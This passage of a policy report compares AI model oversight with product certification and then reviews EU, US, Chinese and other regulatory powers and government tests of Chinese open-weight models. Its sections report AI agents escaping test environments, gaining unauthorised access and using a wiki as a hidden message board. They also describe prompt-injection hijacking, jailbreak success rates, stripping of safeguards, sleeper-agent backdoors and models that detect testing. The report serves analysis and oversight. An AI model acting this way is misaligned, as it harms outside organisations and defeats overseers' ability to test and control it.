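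The result supports certification only where someone acts on the certificate. Honest readings mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An importing country can only keep products out of its own market. It could still copy much of the design by assigning certifiers to foreign manufacturers, paying the certifiers from a common fund and retesting some certified products. Retesting is probably the easiest part to adopt, because it needs no access to the factory.

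### A certifier that missed fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a valid CE mark for years while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV audited PIP's quality system regularly, but it announced its visits, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

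One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not using approved silicone if it had looked at the company's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. Such a body had to act only when there was evidence that a device might not comply (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017)).

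That rule gave certifiers a poor incentive, because a body that never checked closely would rarely find the evidence that obliged it to investigate further. The court found that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left their liability to national law (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts had already disagreed. A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, while the German courts that had heard such cases did not, according to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

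The EU tightened its rules with the medical device regulation that took effect in 2021, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices. This addresses the way PIP deceived its auditors. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, a conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

A chemical analysis of the gel would probably also have exposed PIP's fraud, if it had used implants from a hospital storeroom rather than samples that PIP had supplied. Any country that imported the implants could have run this test, but each had reason to rely on the certificate.

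### Volkswagen and the unexpected test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, a carmaker needs approval from only one country's authority, usually Germany's in Volkswagen's case, and the other countries accept it. The United States certifies cars itself, relying largely on the manufacturer's tests. In both places, the cars ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds.

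In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid for the study and expected it to show that diesels sold in the United States were clean. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test.

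The cars contained software that detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them afterwards. The fault's frequency r was therefore zero in the laboratory, so more tests there would not have helped. AI models that can tell when they are being tested pose a similar problem for evaluators.

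Volkswagen blamed technical problems for the high emissions found in road tests, and in late 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the cars again and found emissions still too high. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

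European researchers had also measured high diesel emissions on the road years before the scandal. They found a gap between laboratory and road results across many makes, so it was easy to blame an unrealistic test, and European regulators did not press any one company to explain the gap. The American limit was also much stricter, so the same car exceeded it by a larger multiple. Destination-side testing worked here because independent researchers departed from the official procedure and a regulator that controlled a valuable market followed up.

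The threat of American penalties had still failed to deter Volkswagen for years. The company had a lot to lose, with large operations in the United States, where it eventually paid around $20 billion. But it presumably believed that nobody would test its cars outside the laboratory, so the expected loss looked small. After a check in the United States exposed a weakness in European oversight, the EU partly repaired it by requiring road tests for new car models from 2017.

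## What powers do governments have over AI models built abroad?

Several governments can order a foreign AI company to stop serving their territory, but few check a model before people start using it. The main exception is China, which checks AI services before the public can use them. The European Union has the broadest powers, but since they took effect in August 2026 it has publicly used only the mildest, a request for information. The United States tests Chinese models but has not restricted what private companies do with them.

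### What the EU asks of a foreign developer

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is a provider, and a provider in Singapore has the same duties as one in Paris. Offering the model for free also counts as placing it on the market, so publishing the weights for download can be enough to bring the company under the law.

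According to the law firm WSGR, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that released a model in July 2025 can therefore offer it for two years before having to meet any of these duties, and by then few people will probably still be using it.

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. It is a little like an auditor, but the provider chooses and pays it, as with notified bodies. The Act's fines for model providers do not apply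 to the representative, so it risks less than the provider does.

The provider must also document how it trained and tested the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that line. The duties, which are the part of the law closest to a factory inspection, require providers to evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

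Open-source models get exemptions, but only if they do not pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
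| Risk evaluation, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption matters most for Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights under open licences. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold, to train V3, its main model of late 2024. A similar open-source model released today would need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but no EU representative and no risk evaluation, unless the Commission decided otherwise. The largest Chinese models may now exceed the threshold, in which case open publication does not exempt them.

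The law can also shift responsibility to a company within its jurisdiction. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and a European company builds a product on it anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. This resembles the American rule that makes food importers check their suppliers. It has the same weakness, since the European company did not train the model and may be unable to document how it was trained.

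Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send the others more requests for information. The Paris MoU similarly rewards careful shipowners with longer gaps between inspections.

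### From a request to a recall

The AI Office's powers come in steps of increasing severity.

The EU can demand documents and information from AI developers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores the first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it still does not answer. False or incomplete answers can also lead to a fine.

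If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through the interface customers use or by other means, including the source code. This power goes further than a port inspection in one respect, because a port inspector cannot demand to see how the shipyard works.

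The AI Office's strongest step is to order changes. It can require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It will usually hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes there legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which a company can settle by offering to change its behaviour.

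Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

Under the deterrence formula, the effect of a fine depends heavily on the size of the company. Suppose meeting the systemic-risk duties costs €20 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, so complying is cheaper if it expects more than about a 7% chance of that fine. A laboratory with a turnover of €100 million faces at most €15 million, so the fine alone would not make it comply even if it were certain to be caught. Losing the European market would be a bigger threat to most companies, but not to one that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

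Unlike a detained ship, a model normally stays on the market while the AI Office investigates, and the investigation may well last longer than the model's commercial life.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm acts as EU representative for AI providers, so he has seen the process first-hand, but he also has an interest in companies taking it seriously. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

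The requests covered two subjects, and the number of recipients probably differed between them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions, which went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries.

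Some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission was already in close contact with some providers, so it sent its safety questions mainly to companies outside these informal talks (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Choosing companies this way rewards cooperation, much as a clean record is rewarded in Harrington's model. But a company's willingness to talk is weak evidence that its models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in regular contact with the Commission, had the summer's best-known incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging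 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In October the European Commission disclosed that it had sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which is based on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

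These requests show how much the AI Office relies on companies to report their own faults. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. By contrast, a port inspector who doubts a shipowner's papers can inspect the engine room.

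There is no public sign that any Chinese developer received a request. The Commission has not published the list of recipients, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu, and "Asia" could mean Japan or South Korea. No Chinese developer seems to have publicly named an EU representative either, although a company could appoint one without announcing it. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) found no Chinese model developers among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and the only Chinese company it found there was the computer maker Lenovo. Signing was voluntary, so the developers' absence shows a lack of interest at most.

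The AI Office does not appear to have used its stronger powers yet. In September a Commission spokesman publicly warned that it could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen describes this as the first such warning about particular incidents. In November several campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, since the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

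Some testing happens by consent. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, access had depended entirely on the developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission can now require access, which may be part of the reason companies agree.

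### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, counting more than 40 people in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

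The AI Office has 36 evaluators, roughly one for each of the 30 or so companies it contacted in its first round of requests. Even fewer companies make models with systemic risk. No customs service comes close to that ratio of evaluators to companies, and the FDA's 200 drug inspectors cover thousands of sites.

Coverage should therefore be easy for the AI Office, but achieving a high detection rate is harder, since 36 people have to find faults in models that thousands of better-paid engineers built, and new versions appear every few months. Hiring more people would help only if they could find faults the developers had missed. The EU also pays outside contractors for technical help, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

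### The United States: testing without a gate

The American position on Chinese models is almost the reverse of the EU's. The United States has a capable testing body but no general system for approving or removing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers and published the results. But it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies, so a bad result has no automatic consequence. Unlike port inspectors, who can detain foreign ships, CAISI cannot block a model.

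The US Commerce Department can prohibit transactions involving information technology from countries it treats as adversaries, including China. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could probably also ban a chatbot that runs on Chinese servers. As of November 2026, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions were possible if Chinese companies were found to have copied American models by training on their output.

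Limits on government use go further. The defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems, and several states have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. A government can always refuse to buy something, and doing so requires no inspection. But the limits leave gaps. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

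In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The plan is meant to discourage the use of Chinese models by embarrassing companies, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It is unclear whether it has much support.

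Airbnb's case shows why the government is considering pressure on users. The company says it runs only open-weight Chinese models, through approved American service providers, and keeps the data separate. Alibaba does not supply that service, so an order against Alibaba would not interrupt it. To do that, the government would have to act against American companies that have broken no law.

Customers would learn from disclosure where a model came from but not whether it is safe. The Paris MoU also lists ships by origin, but its lists are based on thousands of inspections. A notice that a company uses Qwen would be based on none, unless the government tied it to test results. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, so many buyers evidently know the origin and do not mind.

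### China, South Korea and Italy

China has the strictest entry requirements. Since August 2023, companies have had to file any generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice this covers public chatbots. The company must submit a safety assessment, and officials can test the service before accepting the filing. Services that a company uses only internally are exempt.

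Under the technical standard for these assessments, published in 2024, companies were to sample at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% of them had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content. A model that fails one time in ten can pass, so the test cannot rule out rare faults, but it does set a minimum standard before anyone uses the service.

The same standard required companies to build public services only on models that had themselves been filed. This shuts out foreign models without explicitly banning them. If a foreign company offers an unapproved service from abroad, the regulator can have network operators block it. China can enforce its rule at the border because it already filters the internet on a far larger scale than European and American governments do.

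South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea if they pass any of several thresholds, such as a million daily users there. The maximum fine for failing to do so is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A company the size of OpenAI could expect to lose almost nothing by ignoring the rule, so compliance depends on companies wanting good relations with the government.

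South Korea's data protection authority got quicker results under an older law. In February 2025 it found that DeepSeek's app did not meet Korean privacy rules. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted shortcomings and suspended new downloads. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms.

Italy had less success with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

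Two years earlier, the Italian authority had issued a similar order against OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy information and returned after about a month. Both cases involved the same authority and the same law, so the companies probably responded differently because they valued the European market differently. The order against DeepSeek covered only personal data. Italians could still legally download DeepSeek's weights and run the model on their own computers, where the company receives no data.

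### Compared with detaining a ship

| Who checks | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Port inspectors | When a ship calls at a port | The ship, until its owner repairs it |
| EU AI Office | After release | Supply of the model in the EU |
| CAISI (United States) | Mostly after release | Nothing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before a public launch | The service, at home or from abroad |
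| South Korea's AI ministry | After release | Conduct that breaks the law, with small fines |
| Italian data protection authority | After release | Use of Italians' personal data |

A port inspector can detain a ship, so the owner has to respond even if it has no office or other assets in the country. An AI regulator can usually stop only a service or a sale. That is enough when a company runs the model on its own servers and wants access to the market, which is roughly the position of American AI companies in Europe. This power is much less useful against a company that publishes its model's weights and leaves the market.

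The country of origin caused the quickest shutdown of an advanced model so far. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline around the world. The controls were soon lifted, but Huxiu reports that the episode pushed some European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The AI Office also has the least control over these models.

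## What can tests of a foreign AI model show?

Open-weight models are the easiest for a government to test because inspectors can download them like anyone else, though they are also the hardest to withdraw. Tests show fairly well what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it. They reveal little about how the developer made it, and they can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

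The main public evidence comes from tests of Chinese models by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These tests rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Five tests in ten months

| Model | Results published | What the testers measured | Capability compared with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks of ability, security and political bias | Behind the best one on almost every benchmark |
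| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks of ability, political bias in 4 languages | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks of ability, cost | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks of ability, hijacking, misuse | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2 hacking tests | Far behind the newest models |

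In the first test, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The models differed most on security. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as email to carry out tasks, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these hidden instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared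 with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI's next test showed that such bias can depend on language. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of this bias. CAISI's reports on the three later models include no test of political bias, so it is unclear whether newer models behave the same way.

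For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the scores from its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, on a scale where 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

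A single ability score doesn't show how much a model's relative strength varies by task. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of maths problems, but lost to it by 44% to 60% on rewriting programs in another programming language.

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The best time for an outside test is between a model's release and the publication of its weights, when outsiders can use the model but cannot yet download it. However, neither UK AISI nor CAISI had the power to delay publication of the weights.

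The test was also limited. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

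In the other test, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. If the true success rate is 10%, a very rough estimate from ten attempts, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so an attacker's chances against a well-protected company would be much lower.

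### Inside the GLM-5.2 test

The most detailed public report on a recent Chinese model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, published the model's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests, one on science questions and one on competition mathematics, and got matching scores.

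| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Public | 21% | 38% | 41% |

The science questions hardly distinguish the models, because all of them answer nearly everything correctly. PortBench is more informative, partly because CAISI wrote it and keeps the tasks private, whereas a public benchmark's answers may be in the text that developers train models on. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

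CAISI tested how well models resist hijacking in a simulated office with email, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. It then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Together with DeepSeek's results the year before, this suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security.

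The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered the biology questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

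CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own online service could give different results, especially for security and misuse, since a company can put filters around a model it hosts. CAISI's results therefore apply best to people who download and run the model themselves.

### Identical copies

Unmodified copies of a model file are identical, so one thorough test covers all of them. Port and drug inspectors don't have this advantage, because a ship's condition changes between visits and tablets in the same batch can differ. Coverage of unmodified copies is therefore close to complete, and the value of the inspection depends on the detection rate.

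Different inspectors can also test the same model and compare results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report, 24% in its joint report with UK AISI, and 21% in the final version of a Japanese test, which is good agreement for such a new technique.

The Japanese test also shows that a single inspection can be badly wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and at first scored it 0.61 out of 16, well below the older model. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings, including whether the model received its own earlier reasoning at each step. The score rose to 8.34, above the 5.22 of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

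With the first settings, the institute would have rated one of the strongest open-weight hacking models as nearly harmless. Reproducing the developer's scores, as CAISI does, might not have caught the error, because the benchmarks CAISI reproduces are question-and-answer tests and the error affected long tasks with tools. But CAISI also follows the developer's recommended settings, including the one for keeping earlier reasoning.

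### Updates, altered copies and missing safeguards

A test's results apply only to the version tested. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 used the same underlying model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but it scored about two and a half times as high in the corrected Japanese test. It built eight attacks of the most serious kind, up from none for GLM-5.2.

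Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after that period was due to end. The results for Kimi K3 also became outdated quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched an advanced American model from June on three new simulated networks.

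Users can also alter an open-weight model. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which investigated Chinese models in 2026, notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A buyer of such a product may not know that a test of the original model exists. Even a buyer who finds the test can't be sure that it still applies, because the company may have trained the model further.

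Safeguards are the easiest part of a model to change. According to the House committee, anyone can remove them from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. UK AISI needed even less effort with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when the testers tried again.

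Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, so they have an interest in that result. But the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

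A government learns more from an open-weight model's capability scores than from its refusal rates, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals. The risk then depends on how good the model is at hacking.

### What the finished model does not reveal

Inspectors cannot read a model's training data from its weights. The House committee says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Evidence of such copying comes from the American companies' account records, and testing the finished model would be unlikely to prove it.

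Tests sometimes pick up traces of a model's training data. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. The model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. The scores may therefore overstate how well the model would find flaws in unfamiliar code.

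Tests of a finished model reveal even less about the training process and the laboratory's security. They do not show whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release, ignored warnings from its staff, or protected its unreleased models against theft. As with heparin, tests detect mainly the problems that testers thought to look for.

Behaviour that appears only after a particular input is the hardest to find by testing. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The fault's frequency r would be close to zero for a tester who did not vary the year.

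The American security company CrowdStrike found a possible real case in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of its answers to neutral requests, but in about 27% when asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning other subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive also raised the rate.

The result is weak evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike itself thought it was more likely an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party's political rules. An increase from 19% to 27% is also easy to miss. A tester would first have to think of mentioning Tibet, and would then need about 400 answers to prompts with the phrase and 400 to prompts without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

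Recent models also often recognise a test as a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

### Asking questions or opening the model

Testers can find much more when they have a model's weights and training data than when they can only send it questions. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. Because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, the comparison cannot show which mattered more, and four teams is a very small sample.

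Governments testing a Chinese open-weight model are in between, because they have the weights but not the data. They can still learn much more with the weights than by only asking the model questions. CAISI could run its full set of tests on GLM-5.2, while the institutes could run only a few on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Testers who run the model themselves can also keep complete records, and Japan's institute found its mistake by reading the logs.

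Governments have better access to Chinese open-weight models than to American closed ones in one respect. To measure the full hacking ability of the leading American models, CAISI used versions with their external filters switched off, which only the developers could provide. It could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, and Z.ai had no way to treat CAISI differently from other users.

The institutes have not used this access fully. With the weights, they could retrain a model to remove its refusals, as a criminal might, or tune it for hacking and then measure what it can do. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro, and says it probably underestimated both models slightly.

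### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An agency with that brief could easily choose tests that favour American models.

Test results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, the gap was eight months. CAISI says it fixed its list in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but CAISI still chose which five fields to cover and gave each equal weight.

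Other testers have reached similar figures, at least for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

The cost comparisons are easier to criticise, because the result depends heavily on which American model CAISI picks. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which companies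 charge). That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an American model that performed similarly on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's rule makes sense for a buyer, who would compare the cheapest suitable models, but it also makes American models look as competitive as possible.

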